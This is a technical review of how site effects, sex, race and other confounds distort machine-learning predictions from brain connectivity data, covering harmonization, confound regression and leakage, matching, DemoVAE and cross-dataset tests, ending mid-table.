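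Matching site averages perfectly does not make individual scans comparable. *Cross-vendor reliability of functional and structural brain connectivity in a travelling cohort* reports on ten people scanned on machines from two manufacturers. The average reliability of their connectivity measurements, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.219 before ComBat harmonization and 0.223 after.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning beyond Site Bias for OOD Generalization in Brain Networks* that linear corrections for age or sex across pooled sites can also leave differences behind. For example, suppose a connection strengthens by 0.01 per year of age at one site and 0.03 at another, and a shared correction subtracts 0.02 per year. If patients at the second site are five years older than controls there, a difference of 0.05 remains, and a model could mistake it for an effect of the illness.

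Yamashita and colleagues could use a safer method because their travelling participants let them estimate the scanner effects directly. They subtracted only those effects and left differences between the sites' participants in place. The method reduced the scanner effects by only 29%, and it requires people to travel to every scanner while that scanner is still in use.

### Do people vary in the same ways at every site?

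ComBat adjusts one connection at a time, so two sites can have the same averages and spreads afterwards and still differ in which connections vary together across people. *Mitigating site effects in covariance for machine learning in neuroimaging data* reports such differences in anatomical scans. Fan and colleagues investigated whether these differences affect how well a connectivity model trained at one ABIDE site works at another.

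The analysis began with effective rank, which measures how many distinct patterns account for the differences between people. A pattern is a set of connections that strengthen or weaken together. If pattern i accounts for a share pᵢ of the total variation, the effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). Ten patterns with equal shares give an effective rank of 10. If one pattern accounts for 90% of the variation and nine others share the rest equally, the effective rank is 1.7.

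Each ABIDE participant had 6,670 connections, but the effective rank of the data was 108.5, out of a possible 786 for 787 people. A classifier using only about 108 of the leading patterns predicted autism as well as one using every connection.

Subspace alignment measures how much two sites' leading patterns overlap. For each of the 16 sites with at least 20 people, the team found the ten patterns that accounted for most of the variation and calculated their overlap with those of every other site. An overlap of 1 means the two sets span the same differences between people, and 0 means they have nothing in common. The average was 0.195, which probably overstates how much the sites differ, because estimates from a few dozen people are noisy and even two random halves of one site would not match perfectly.

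The team then trained a classifier at each site and tested it at each of the other 15. Classifiers transferred better between sites whose patterns overlapped more. The correlation between overlap and AUC was 0.418, so overlap accounted for about 17% of the variation in transfer. After they adjusted for differences between the two sites in sample size, share of patients, age, sex ratio and average connectivity, the standardised association was 0.394 and only just significant (p = 0.044). They had no data on head motion.

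Sample size could still explain part of this. Two small sites would tend to have low measured overlap because their patterns are noisy, and poor transfer because the classifier has little training data. The adjustment used the difference in size between two sites, which is near zero whether both are small or both are large. Fan and colleagues write that alignment remained informative after they cut every site to 20 people, but they don't give the correlation.

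They also tested the effect of alignment at the six largest sites. They trained a classifier on half of a site's participants and rotated the leading patterns in the other half, keeping the averages and variation the same. The AUC fell from about 0.63 to 0.53. An equally large change to a pattern unrelated to diagnosis made almost no difference. This confirms that misalignment is enough to ruin transfer, as expected, because a classifier that relies on certain patterns is unlikely to work once they are replaced. The test doesn't show that real sites differ in this way or, if they do, whether scanners or recruitment are responsible.

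### Site and sex in autism data

Sex differences in autism data are hard to separate from site effects because few participants are female. In Fuentes and Patterson's sample, only 141 of the 860 ABIDE participants (16.4%) were female, an average of seven per site, or three or four in each diagnostic group if they divide evenly. A difference between the sexes at one site is therefore hard to tell from chance, and a difference in the pooled data may reflect which sites recruited the girls and women.

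The Japanese autism data are more lopsided. All 49 autistic participants came from one site, and 45 of them were men. Men made up 87% of participants at that site and 53% elsewhere. A model that compared the autistic group with controls from every site could succeed by detecting autism, the scanner or sex. Using only controls from the same site would remove the scanner difference but not all of the sex difference, because women made up 8% of the autistic group and 20% of those controls. Labeling every man autistic and every woman a control would give a balanced accuracy of 56% in that comparison.

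A mostly male sample can also hide patterns that differ in females. In *Conditional Variational Autoencoder for Functional Connectivity Analysis of Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Sidulova and Park (2023) trained three types of neural network to reconstruct the scans of non-autistic ABIDE participants. They then had the networks reconstruct scans from autistic people, which should make the connectivity look more typical, and compared the connectivity in each reconstruction with the original.

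In all three networks, autistic males had unusually strong connectivity between the salience network, which directs attention to important events, and the limbic network, which is involved in emotion and memory. In autistic females, this connectivity was weaker than usual. Some findings held for both sexes, including weaker connectivity between the limbic and default mode networks in most comparisons.

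When Sidulova and Park also gave the networks each person's age, sex and diagnosis, the male and female patterns became more alike, which they interpret as a reduction in sex bias. But greater similarity isn't necessarily an improvement, since the networks could have obscured a real difference. The reversal also needs confirmation, because the test set had 41 autistic people, and only about seven of them were female if the share of females was the same as in Fuentes and Patterson's sample. The networks also had no information about site, so if those females came mainly from one or two scanners, a site difference could look like a sex difference.

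## What happens to accuracy when sex, race or other confounds are removed or matched?

Accuracy usually falls, sometimes to the level of a null model. The size of the drop depends on both the shortcut and the method used to control for it. One common method can instead raise accuracy by leaking the confound into the corrected features.

A model can use a demographic shortcut only if the features reveal the group and the target differs between groups, so researchers can block the shortcut by removing either condition. Confound regression and neural networks such as DemoVAE are meant to remove group information from the brain data. In matching, researchers leave the brain data unchanged and select participants so that the confound and the target are no longer related.

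Researchers can check whether a correction has removed the link between the confounds and the brain data or the link between the confounds and the outcome. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* predicted binge drinking from anatomical scans, with sex and recruitment site as confounds. It used the brain data to predict drinking, sex and site, and then used sex and site alone to predict drinking. After successful confound regression, the brain data should no longer predict sex or site. After successful matching or resampling, the brain data may still predict both, but sex and site should no longer predict drinking.

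Adding the confound to the model as an extra feature leaves it correlated with both the brain data and the target. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) explain in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* why this method, common in conventional statistics, doesn't control for the confound in a predictive model. In a conventional analysis, researchers interpret each variable's coefficient, and adding the confound changes what the other coefficients mean. But they usually judge a predictive model by its overall accuracy, which an informative confound will raise.

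### Confound regression

For each connection j, researchers fit a straight line that predicts its strength in person i from that person's confound, cᵢ, and keep what is left over:

x̃ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ − (âⱼ + b̂ⱼcᵢ)

If a connection strengthens by 0.01 per year of age, the correction subtracts 0.10 more from a 20-year-old than from a 10-year-old. If the confound is a label with two values, such as sex in these datasets, the correction subtracts each group's average. With several confounds, the coefficients for all the connections come from

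B̂ = (CᵀC)⁻¹CᵀX

where X has a row for each person and a column for each connection, and C has a row for each person, a column for each confound and a column of ones. The corrected data are X − CB̂.

The target can be corrected in the same way. *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI* compared six strategies and chose to correct both the connectivity and the target when predicting age, fluid intelligence and neuroticism, but only the connectivity when predicting sex. Sex is a class label, and subtracting brain size from it would not leave a class to predict. Head size and head motion were the most troublesome confounds for intelligence. Scores tended to be higher in people with larger heads and lower in people who moved more.

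### Why the coefficients must come from the training folds

Many teams have fitted the confound regression to the whole dataset before cross-validation, which leaks information from the test participants into the training data. This tends to make the model look less accurate than it is, although leakage usually has the opposite effect.

The extreme case, in which the confound is the target itself, shows why. Suppose a study has ten men and ten women, and sex is regressed out of a connection's values across all 20, so that each sex now averages zero. If the eight men in the training folds happen to average 0.1, their values sum to 0.8, so the two men left out must sum to −0.8 and average −0.4. Likewise, if the eight training women average −0.1, the two women left out average 0.4. A model that learns from the training folds that men have higher values will get the sexes backwards in the test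 fold, where women have the higher average.

A confound that is only correlated with the target has a weaker effect of the same kind. Among connections unrelated to the target, sample correlations with the target scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√N for N people. Whole-data regression multiplies this scatter by √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between confound and target. Snoek and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.63 between brain size and sex, which makes the scatter 22% narrower than chance would produce. In their simulations, the width of the scatter predicted how far accuracy fell below chance.

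They also tried to identify sex from the anatomical scans of 217 adults while controlling for brain size. When they fitted the regression to the whole dataset, accuracy was significantly below chance in some analyses. This no longer happened when they fitted the coefficients to the training folds and applied them unchanged to the test fold.

More, Eickhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, ran the same comparison on functional connectivity. They classified sex in 377 HCP participants, using 12,720 connections and treating brain size and age as confounds, and then tested the models on 54 other HCP participants. Their more successful algorithm was partial least squares, which condenses the connections into a few weighted sums that vary with the target. These are the balanced accuracies that More and colleagues report for it, without rescaling the features:

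| Confound regression | Cross-validation (377 people) | New participants (54 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 76.1% |
| Fitted to the whole dataset | 45.5% | 65.4% |
| Fitted to the training folds | 57.5% | 65.4% |

The two corrected models scored the same on the new participants, probably because they were the same model. Both methods fit the regression to all 377 people before the final test, so they differ only during cross-validation. Whole-data regression therefore did not harm the final model, but its cross-validation estimate was worse than guessing even though the model worked moderately well. The training-fold estimate was also below the final result, but that gap could be chance, since the standard error with 54 people is between six and seven percentage points.

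In the doctoral dissertation *Building confound-free and generalizable machine learning workflows with neuroimaging data*, More (2024) takes the remaining accuracy as evidence that men's and women's brains differ in functional organisation even after accounting for size. The connectivity results support this only weakly. With ridge regression in place of partial least squares, the corrected connectivity gave a balanced accuracy of 50.0% both in cross-validation and on the new participants. The evidence was somewhat stronger for a measure of how closely the signals of neighbouring voxels agree. With rescaled features, this measure still classified sex with 63.4% accuracy in cross-validation and 66.5% on the new participants.

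More and colleagues also tested their models on eNKI, a dataset from another scanner with 484 people aged 6 to 85. Correcting the eNKI scans with the HCP regression coefficients gave an accuracy of 61.9% for connectivity, and fitting new coefficients within eNKI gave about 60%. Fitting one regression to the pooled datasets worked worst, with an accuracy of 50.1% in eNKI, although cross-validated accuracy in the HCP was 77.7%, almost as high as with no correction. The pooled regression left brain size correlated with the features in both datasets, perhaps because a single line mostly followed the differences between the datasets. Checking whether the corrected features still correlate with the confound would reveal this kind of failure.

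### When the correction leaks the confound

Confound regression can leak information even when its coefficients are fitted to the training folds. Correcting a new person's data uses that person's own confound value, which can encode the value in the corrected features. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) found in *Confound-leakage* that non-linear models can then recover it.

Subtracting each group's average from a feature with few possible values can make the groups easier to separate. Suppose that 50% of patients and 52% of controls answer yes to a question, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and that a researcher uses diagnosis itself as the confound. After the subtraction, patients have values of 0.50 or −0.50 and controls have 0.48 or −0.52. The averages are now equal, as intended, but a decision tree, which sorts people with a series of thresholds, can separate the groups perfectly by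 cutting at −0.51, 0 and 0.49. A linear model can't do this with one feature, because the groups alternate along the scale.

Hamdan and colleagues treated the prediction target as the confound in ten public datasets, none of them from brain imaging. Linear correction should have removed all linear information about the target from the features, and the accuracy of linear models fell as expected. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, improved on seven of the ten datasets. In one example, a small decision tree predicted whether bank customers would open a deposit account, and its AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.98 after the correction. The corrected features had a median correlation of 0.99 with the originals.

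Accuracy can rise after confound removal because of leakage or because removing irrelevant variation uncovers a real signal. To tell the two apart, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled each feature among the participants before the regression, which destroys any relationship with the target. With the shuffled features, the bank model had an AUC of 0.48 without the correction and 0.99 with it, so the information about the target must have come from the correction.

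The same thing happened with a realistic confound. The team tried to detect attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from 6,016 features of speech in 126 people. The AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 when they regressed out age, sex, education and depression score. It was 0.91 when they regressed out depression alone, and 0.84 when they shuffled the features before doing so. Depression correlated with ADHD at 0.61 in this balanced sample, so the depression score by itself should predict ADHD with an AUC of about 0.86 if it is normally distributed. The model trained on shuffled features had evidently recovered nearly all the information about depression that the regression was meant to remove.

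Connectivity values are continuous, so the problem with yes-or-no features hardly applies to them. But skewed features can leak too, and the leak grows as more of them are added. With 100 random features and the target as the confound, a random forest reached an R² of 0.23 after the correction if the features were skewed, and −0.04 if they were normally distributed. Hamdan and colleagues did not test connectivity data, so it is unclear how serious the leak is there. The leak shouldn't affect the ridge and logistic models behind most of the results on race and achievement. For neural networks and random forests, the shuffling test takes little effort and is worth running, including after harmonisation between sites.

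An analysis can pass the test and still have leakage. In one of the team's simulations, the leakage depended on how the feature and the confound varied together, and shuffling hid it. Researchers also don't always run the test before blaming leakage. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports slightly better predictions after removing sex, age and education, and attributes the improvement to leakage because the confounds were strongly related to the target and there were many features. That is plausible, but removing noise could also produce a small improvement.

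### Matching

Matching can remove the association between group and target without altering anyone's scan. For example, researchers could pair Black and White participants who have the same achievement score. Race would then not predict the score within the matched sample, even if a model could still predict race perfectly from connectivity.

The difficulty is choosing the pairs. Suppose that two Black participants scored 90 and 94, and two White participants scored 93 and 86. The differences between them are:

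| | White, 93 | White, 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Black, 90 | 3 | 4 |
| Black, 94 | 1 | 8 |

If participants are matched in order, each with the closest remaining partner, 90 is paired with 93 and 94 is left with 86, for a total difference of 11. Pairing 90 with 86 and 94 with 93 gives a total of only 5. Two groups of 20 people can be paired in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, too many to try one by one.

The Hungarian method efficiently finds the pairing with the lowest total. It subtracts the smallest number in each row from that row, which turns the table above into (0, 1) and (0, 7), then does the same for each column, giving (0, 0) and (0, 6). Every complete pairing uses one number from each row and column, so these subtractions lower all the totals equally and do not change which is lowest. Only one complete pairing now consists entirely of zeros, 90 with 86 and 94 with 93, so it must be the best.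 Larger tables usually need further rounds of subtraction and addition. In practice, each number can combine differences in several variables, such as score, age and head motion, and researchers can reject pairs that are too far apart.

Propensity scores are a simpler way to match on many variables. A propensity score is the estimated probability that someone belongs to a group, given their other characteristics. Suppose a logistic regression estimates the probability of being a patient from −4 + 0.1 × age, plus 1 for men. A 40-year-old female patient and a 30-year-old male control both get a total of 0, which means a probability of 50%, so they can form a pair despite differing in age and sex. Across many such pairs, the patients and controls should have similar ages and proportions of men if the regression is right. Neither method balances variables that the researchers left out.

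Both methods also discard people who have no counterpart, and they discard more when the groups differ more. In the PNC, the achievement scores of Black and White participants differ by 13 points on average. If the groups were the same size and the scores normally distributed, only about 66% of people would have a counterpart with the same score. Both matched groups would average about 102, midway between the original averages, so the Black participants would have unusually high scores for their group and the White participants unusually low ones. Results from this sample might not hold for either population.

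Matching would be close to useless for grip strength. Weber and colleagues warn that pairing men and women of equal strength would discard much of the data at the high and low ends. The averages and standard deviations in their test sample imply that only about 15% of people could be matched, and nearly all of them would be fairly weak men or fairly strong women.

Removing participants to match a sample can also bias accuracy upwards. Snoek and colleagues removed participants until brain size was no longer correlated with sex, but this did not reduce their classifier's performance. In simulations, they traced the problem to the selection process, which tended to discard the people hardest to classify. A matched sample can therefore make a model look more accurate than it would be on everyone else, even though the sample's smaller size makes training harder.

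Oversampling avoids discarding anyone by duplicating data from people in under-represented combinations, such as female heavy drinkers. The duplicates add no information, and all copies of a person's data need to stay in the same cross-validation fold so that the model isn't tested on people whose data it was trained on.

### DemoVAE step by step

Regression treats each connection separately. DemoVAE, the neural network that Orlichenko and colleagues built for the PNC and BSNIP data, instead learns a compressed description of the whole matrix that should contain no demographic information. It is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers (called latent features), reconstructs the input from them, and can generate new examples from random latent features. The procedure has four parts:

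1. An encoder turns each person's connectivity matrix, x, into latent features, z.
2. A decoder tries to rebuild the matrix from z together with the person's age, sex and race, and in BSNIP also their diagnosis. Since the decoder receives the demographics directly, the latent features don't need to carry them.
3. A penalty discourages any correlation between latent features and demographics. It is the average of ρ(zⱼ, yₖ)² over every latent feature j and demographic variable k, so it is zero only when all these correlations are zero.
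4. Classifier guidance makes the decoder use the demographics it receives. During training, DemoVAE generates artificial matrices from random latent features and chosen demographics. Linear models that the team had already trained on real scans then predict the demographics of each artificial matrix, and DemoVAE pays a penalty when the predictions differ from the chosen values.

Training minimises a weighted sum of the reconstruction error and these penalties, plus two terms that keep the latent features centred on zero and uncorrelated with each other.

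The guidance matters more for generating artificial scans than for removing confounds. Models trained on real PNC scans identified sex and race in the artificial scans with 100% accuracy. Real people are harder to classify, so the artificial scans probably exaggerate the differences between groups.

The team tested the removal by training ridge models to predict school achievement from the latent features. The RMSEs were 15.18 to 15.20, no better than the null model's 15.18, so the latent features had lost the original connectivity's modest predictive ability. For latent features made from genetic data, the RMSE was 15.14.

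Orlichenko and colleagues also examined 169 questionnaire, test and task measures from the PNC. More than half correlated significantly with the original connectivity, but only four correlated with DemoVAE's latent features at p < 0.01. The team concludes that connectivity predicts achievement through demographic information rather than a separate cognitive signal.

### Did DemoVAE remove only the shortcut?

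The penalty covers only linear correlation. For example, a latent feature could always be close to 0 for one group and either −1 or 1, equally often, for the other. Its correlation with group membership would be zero, but its absolute value would identify the group perfectly. A neural network trained on DemoVAE's latent features could use this difference, but a ridge model can't, because any weighted sum of features uncorrelated with race is also uncorrelated with race. The achievement result therefore doesn't depend on the latent features being free of all information about race.

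A bigger worry is that DemoVAE may have removed real signal along with the shortcut. Training the network to minimize reconstruction error favors patterns that account for much of the variation between matrices, whether or not they relate to achievement. Even the average difference between Black and White participants was only about 0.036 per connection, and a pattern related to achievement within each group could be much fainter, in which case losing it would hardly affect the reconstruction.

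For comparison, the team trained an ordinary variational autoencoder without demographics. Its latent features still correlated with more than half of the 169 measures, so compression alone does not erase everything. But those correlations could come mostly from demographics, which are among the easiest patterns to preserve, so they don't show that compression would preserve a weak signal unrelated to demographics.

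The achievement test could also miss a small signal. If the latent features explained 2% of the variance in achievement within each racial group, the RMSE would fall by only about 0.13 points. The reported standard deviations across the random splits, about 0.015 for the connectivity-based latent features, are implausibly small, because the RMSE of even a constant prediction should vary by around 0.6 points between random test sets of 231 people. They therefore can't be used to show that the test was precise enough to detect such a small drop.

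Leakage may also have contributed. The paper describes repeated training and test splits for the ridge models, but doesn't mention retraining DemoVAE for each split. If DemoVAE was trained on all participants at once, it also removed race information from the test participants' data, which would cause the same downward bias as whole-data regression. The bias should be small, because race correlates with achievement at only 0.40, which narrows the spread of chance correlations by about 8%.

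Researchers could test whether DemoVAE destroys real information by planting a signal of known strength. They could choose a faint connectivity pattern, remove its relationship with age, sex and race, and create an artificial score in which the pattern explains, say, 3% of the variance. Ridge regression on the original connectivity, with the demographics regressed out in the training folds, should be able to predict this score if the sample is large enough. If DemoVAE's latent features could not, their failure to predict real achievement would be weak evidence about the brain. Repeating the test with an ordinary autoencoder of the same size would show whether the compression or the demographic penalty caused the loss.

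Removing age could also account for many of the lost correlations among the 169 measures. PNC participants were 8 to 23 years old, and most cognitive abilities improve over those years while connectivity also changes. Some of what the team removed with age may be brain development that contributes to better performance. It also removed sex and race at the same time, so the count of four does not show how much each one mattered. Running DemoVAE with age left in would help separate the effect of age from those of sex and race.

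In BSNIP, five of 32 clinical measures still correlated with the latent features at p < 0.05 after DemoVAE had removed age, sex, race and the diagnosis of schizophrenia. One was the use of antipsychotic medication, and the other four were scores from a single scale of symptom severity. The correlations with the total score (p = 0.00033) and the general symptom score (p = 0.0011) would remain significant after correction for testing 32 measures.

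This shows that DemoVAE keeps some information of clinical interest, but it doesn't establish that connectivity reflects severity directly. DemoVAE did not remove the effects of site, so if some sites recruited sicker patients, the latent features could predict severity by encoding which scanner was used. Medication and head motion could also link connectivity to symptoms. Orlichenko and colleagues suggest that DemoVAE could treat site as another demographic variable, which would address the site confound.

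### Over-adjustment

Removing group differences from the brain data can also remove real effects correlated with group membership. This over-adjustment lowers accuracy, just as removing a shortcut would.

In HCP data, regressing out brain size and age lowered the accuracy of More and colleagues' connectivity models of sex from 78.5% to 57.5%, while matching men and women on grey matter volume lowered the accuracy of Weis and colleagues' classifiers by only four percentage points. The studies used different kinds of classifier, so the figures are not directly comparable, but regression should remove more of the sex signal than matching does. If a connection differs between the sexes for reasons unrelated to brain size, matching on size leaves the difference intact, but regression removes about 40% (0.63²) of the connection's covariance with sex, given a correlation of 0.63 between size and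 sex. Matching can overstate the remaining signal if it discards the people who are hardest to classify, so the part of the sex signal that is independent of brain size may lie between the two results.

Estimating the effect of brain size within one sex and applying that correction to everyone would avoid this loss if size had the same effect in both sexes. But the corrected features would still contain information about sex, so they could still be correlated with brain size. Snoek and colleagues therefore don't regard this as a way to identify what information a classifier uses. Fitting a correction in only one group also doesn't prevent leakage into non-linear models. When Hamdan and colleagues fitted their correction only to people without ADHD, shuffled features still gave an AUC of 0.79.

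Adjusting for more confounds makes over-adjustment more likely. In *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI*, the important confounds for predicting sex included height, weight and head size. Men and women differ so much in these that removing them all may also remove most of the sex difference in connectivity, whatever its origin.

Suppose a model predicts pain sensitivity from connectivity, and its R² falls from 0.10 to 0.05 when researchers remove sex-related variation. Half of its original accuracy may have come from detecting sex and half from a brain mechanism unrelated to sex. Or all of it may have come from one real mechanism that varies as much between the sexes as within them, in which case removing sex discarded the between-sex half. Both explanations fit the same accuracy figures. Li and colleagues found that skipping confound regression raised the number of behavioural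 measures they could predict from 6 to 15 in the HCP and from 10 to 15 in ABCD, and either explanation could apply to the extra measures.

A drop to zero is more informative than a partial drop. If a mechanism also varies among people of the same sex or race, some accuracy should remain after the correction, given enough data and a sufficiently accurate scan. The loss of accuracy in predicting achievement is therefore evidence against a strong mechanism, unless nearly all of the mechanism's variation is between the groups.

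The appropriate amount of adjustment also depends on the purpose. Snoek and colleagues point out that someone who only wants accurate predictions has no reason to remove a confound if it is related to the target in the same way wherever the model is used. But a clinic already knows its patients' age and sex, and asking for them is much cheaper than a scan, so the useful comparison is between a model that uses only age and sex and one that also uses the brain data. That comparison requires no correction, though the brain data could still improve predictions by reflecting something the first model left out, such as income.

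The main methods rest on different assumptions and fail in different ways:

| Method | Main assumptions | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Regression fitted to the whole dataset | The confound has a linear effect on each connection, and using test participants does no harm | Accuracy can fall below chance |
| Regression fitted to the training folds | The confound has a linear effect that is the same in new data | It removes real effects correlated with the confound, and non-linear models may recover the confound |
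| Pairing with the Hungarian method | Enough people have a close counterpart | The sample shrinks, stops representing the population and may lose its hardest cases |
| Propensity-score matching | The groups overlap, and the model of group membership is correct | Individual pairs can differ widely, and variables left out can remain unbalanced |
| Oversampling | The few people duplicated are typical of their group | Copies in both training and test folds inflate accuracy |
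| DemoVAE | Removing linear correlation is enough, and compression keeps the signal of interest | Non-linear traces of the group can remain, and faint real signals can disappear |

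## Can testing on another dataset tell a shortcut from a stable signal?

A test on new data exposes a demographic shortcut only if the link between the group and the target is weaker, absent or reversed in that data. If the link is the same in both datasets, the shortcut works in both. Second datasets in this field usually come from the same country as the first and have group differences in the same direction, so good performance on the second dataset is often weak evidence against a shortcut.

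### A shortcut and a signal in three test sets

Take two groups of equal size, A and B. In the training data, 70% of group A and 30% of group B are high scorers on some test, and everyone else is a low scorer. A pure shortcut model identifies each person's group perfectly and labels everyone in A high and everyone in B low. A pure signal model ignores the group and detects a brain pattern that gives the right label 70% of the time, for high and low scorers in both groups alike. Cross-validation gives both models an accuracy of 70%. In three new datasets, their accuracies would be:

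| Link in the new dataset | High scorers in A | High scorers in B | Shortcut model | Signal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 70% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Reversed | 30% | 70% | 30% | 70% |

A second dataset is a much less useful test if the link between group and score is only somewhat weaker there. If 60% of A and 40% of B were high scorers, the shortcut model would still be right 60% of the time. With 100 test participants, the standard error is about five percentage points, so a drop from 70% to 60% could be partly chance. A new scanner could also cause the drop.

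Researchers can break the link themselves by choosing which people in the second dataset to test on. Suppose it has 1,000 people and the same link as the first, with 350 high and 150 low scorers in group A and the reverse in group B. Taking 150 people from each of the four combinations of group and score gives a test set of 600 with no link. Keeping all 150 low scorers from A and all 150 high scorers from B, but only 64 people from each of the other two combinations, gives a test set of 428 with the link reversed. Marek's team broke the link between neighbourhood and IQ in a similar way, but within ABCD.

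Testing within a single group also distinguishes the two models, even if the link is unchanged. Within group A, the shortcut model's balanced accuracy is 50%, while the signal model's is still 70%.

In practice, the signal model might lose some accuracy in the selected test sets. Test scores are noisy, and low scorers from a group that usually scores high are more likely than other low scorers to have scored below their usual level. A model that detects usual ability would wrongly label many of these people as high scorers. A small drop is therefore compatible with a real signal, but accuracy well below 50% in the reversed set would be hard to explain without a shortcut.

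### Who do the models get wrong?

*Brain–phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes* (Greene, Shen and colleagues, 2022) investigated which people connectivity models misclassify, and whether a model trained on another dataset misclassifies the same kind of people. The study used three American datasets: 129 people scanned at Yale, 163 from a University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) study and 664 from the HCP. The Yale and UCLA studies deliberately recruited many people with mental illness, while the HCP recruited healthy people.

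The Yale participants took 16 tests of abilities such as memory, vocabulary and reasoning. For each test, the team labelled people high scorers if they were at least a third of a standard deviation above the published norm and low scorers if they were at least that far below it, and left out everyone in between. They then held out one person at a time and selected the connections whose strength correlated with the label among the rest. They summed the strengths of the positively correlated connections, did the same for the negatively correlated ones, and used a linear classifier on the two sums to label the held-out person. They repeated this 100 times with different balanced subsets of the training participants.

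Participants were scanned at rest and during several tasks. With the best scanning condition for each test, average accuracy ranged from 51% to 88%, with a mean of 68%, and was above chance for 14 of the 16 tests. Across all conditions and tests, the mean was 60%.

A participant's misclassification frequency is the share of repetitions in which the classifier got that person wrong. If errors were random from one repetition to the next, most people's frequencies would be near 50%, as they were when the team shuffled the labels. With the real labels, the distribution was U-shaped, because the classifier was right about most people in nearly every repetition and wrong about a smaller group just as consistently.

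The U shape is weaker evidence of a systematic cause than it looks. Each person's scan and score were the same in every repetition, and the training sets overlapped heavily, so the classifier would tend to give the same answer for that person each time. Even an error caused by random noise in one scan would recur in nearly all 100 repetitions.

Two other results are more informative. People whom the model misclassified using one scanning condition tended to be misclassified using the others, which noise in a single scan can't explain. Tests with more similar scores also tended to have more similar sets of misclassified people (correlation 0.49). An unusually bad test result could still account for some of the consistency across scans, because every condition used the same score.

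### The profile behind the errors

Five characteristics were related to misclassification in both low and high scorers at Yale. For four of them, the team reported rank correlations with misclassification frequency:

| Characteristic | Among low scorers | Among high scorers |
|---|---|---|
| More education | 0.32 | −0.33 |
| Higher overall cognitive ability | 0.31 | −0.45 |
| Older age | −0.38 | 0.32 |
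| More head motion | −0.40 | 0.48 |

The fifth was race, for which the team separated participants who identified only as white from those in what they call racialized groups. Among high scorers, the median misclassification frequency was 19 percentage points higher in the racialized groups, while among low scorers it was 14 points higher in white participants. The models had no information about race except what the scans contained.

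Greene and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a stereotypical profile of a high scorer, in this case someone younger, more educated and white who moved little in the scanner, and that they failed for people who did not fit it. Misclassification was also related to education and race in the HCP data, and to symptom severity and psychiatric medication in the UCLA data.

A shortcut would produce this pattern, but so could a noisy test. Among people with low scores, those with more education are more likely to have scored below their usual level. A model that detects usual ability would label them high, so its errors would be related to education even without a shortcut. Regressing head motion out of the connections made little difference to who was misclassified, although motion looks like a stronger candidate for a shortcut because it directly alters measured connectivity.

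The invented pure shortcut model misclassifies only low scorers from A and high scorers from B, so the link between group and score is completely reversed among the people it gets wrong. The pure signal model makes errors equally often in every combination of group and score, so the link is the same among the people it gets wrong as among everyone else. The Yale team's results were between these extremes. Education correlated with the average test score at 0.48 among people whom the models classified correctly, and much more weakly among the others. The score's links with age, race and head motion disappeared among the misclassified. That fits a model that combines a shortcut with a real signal, though noisy test scores could also weaken the links.

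A direct check also suggested a mixture. The team took the difference between the two sums of connection strengths and related it to the test score and all the demographic and clinical characteristics together. In most cases, the test score was still significantly related to this difference after they controlled for these characteristics. But a model that included the characteristics always fitted significantly better than one with the score alone.

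### Accuracy and errors transferred together

The Yale and UCLA datasets shared three tests: vocabulary, matrix reasoning and letter–number sequencing, in which people reorder a jumbled list from memory. Models trained on everyone in one dataset classified people in the other more accurately than chance. Greene and colleagues then trained separate models on people whom models from the same dataset had classified correctly and on people those models had misclassified. The training sets were small, with as few as 18 people.

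Models trained on correctly classified people in one dataset worked for correctly classified people in the other, but did worse than chance for misclassified people. Models trained on misclassified people did the reverse. The team then swapped the two sums of connection strengths, which roughly reverses a model's answers. After the swap, models trained on either group classified the other group with 64% accuracy between Yale and UCLA, and 76% between Yale and the HCP. Without it, their accuracy must have been only about 36% and 24%.

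Greene and colleagues interpret this as evidence that connectivity relates to test scores in opposite ways in the two types of participant. But selecting people by their errors builds in much of that reversal, because misclassified people are by definition those whose scores are the opposite of what the model predicted from their connectivity. If the Yale and UCLA models rely on similar connections, each will tend to fail on the people the other got wrong, and a model trained on those people will learn the opposite rule. This would happen even if connectivity related to scores in the same way in everyone and the errors came from noise.

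The result does show that models from different datasets were similar in both their correct and incorrect predictions. In all three datasets, more education went with higher scores and race was related to scores, so a model that relied partly on such a profile would also predict scores in the other datasets and make similar errors there. Mental illness went with lower scores in the Yale and UCLA data, but symptom severity was unrelated to scores in the HCP, so a shortcut based on symptoms should have failed there.

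O'Neill, Pax and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting cognitive functioning in early psychosis*, found a similar pattern in 92 people with early psychosis. Predicted and actual total cognition scores correlated at 0.30. When they used a classifier instead, 38% of participants were each misclassified in more than half of the repetitions. Parents' socioeconomic status correlated with cognition at 0.48 among the people the classifier usually got right, but had no significant relationship with it among the rest.

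In the training dataset, controlling for parental status lowered the accuracy of the original prediction from 0.30 to 0.26, so most of that accuracy did not depend on this measure. The team's external test, in which a model of fluid cognition predicted working memory at another hospital, gave a correlation of 0.46, but with only 18 people the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.76. When the team reversed their model for the misclassified participants, the correlation for fluid cognition went from −0.62 to 0.62, as it had to, because reversing the sign of any set of predictions reverses the sign of their correlation.

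### Transfer between three samples of American children

A larger test came from Adkinson, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-phenotype predictions can survive across diverse real-world data*. They trained ridge models of language ability and executive function (skills such as holding information in mind and switching between rules) on three samples of young people:

- the PNC, with 1,291 participants aged 8 to 21 from the Philadelphia area
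- the Healthy Brain Network (HBN), with 1,110 participants aged 6 to 17 from the New York area
- HCP-Development, with 428 participants aged 8 to 22 from four cities

The studies used different cognitive tests, so the team combined each study's tests into one language score and one executive function score. They weighted the tests using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation. In the PNC and HBN, they calculated the weights from people without usable scans, so the participants used to test the models did not affect them. They did not harmonise the scans between studies.

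Within each dataset, predicted and actual scores correlated as follows:

| Target | PNC | HBN | HCP-Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
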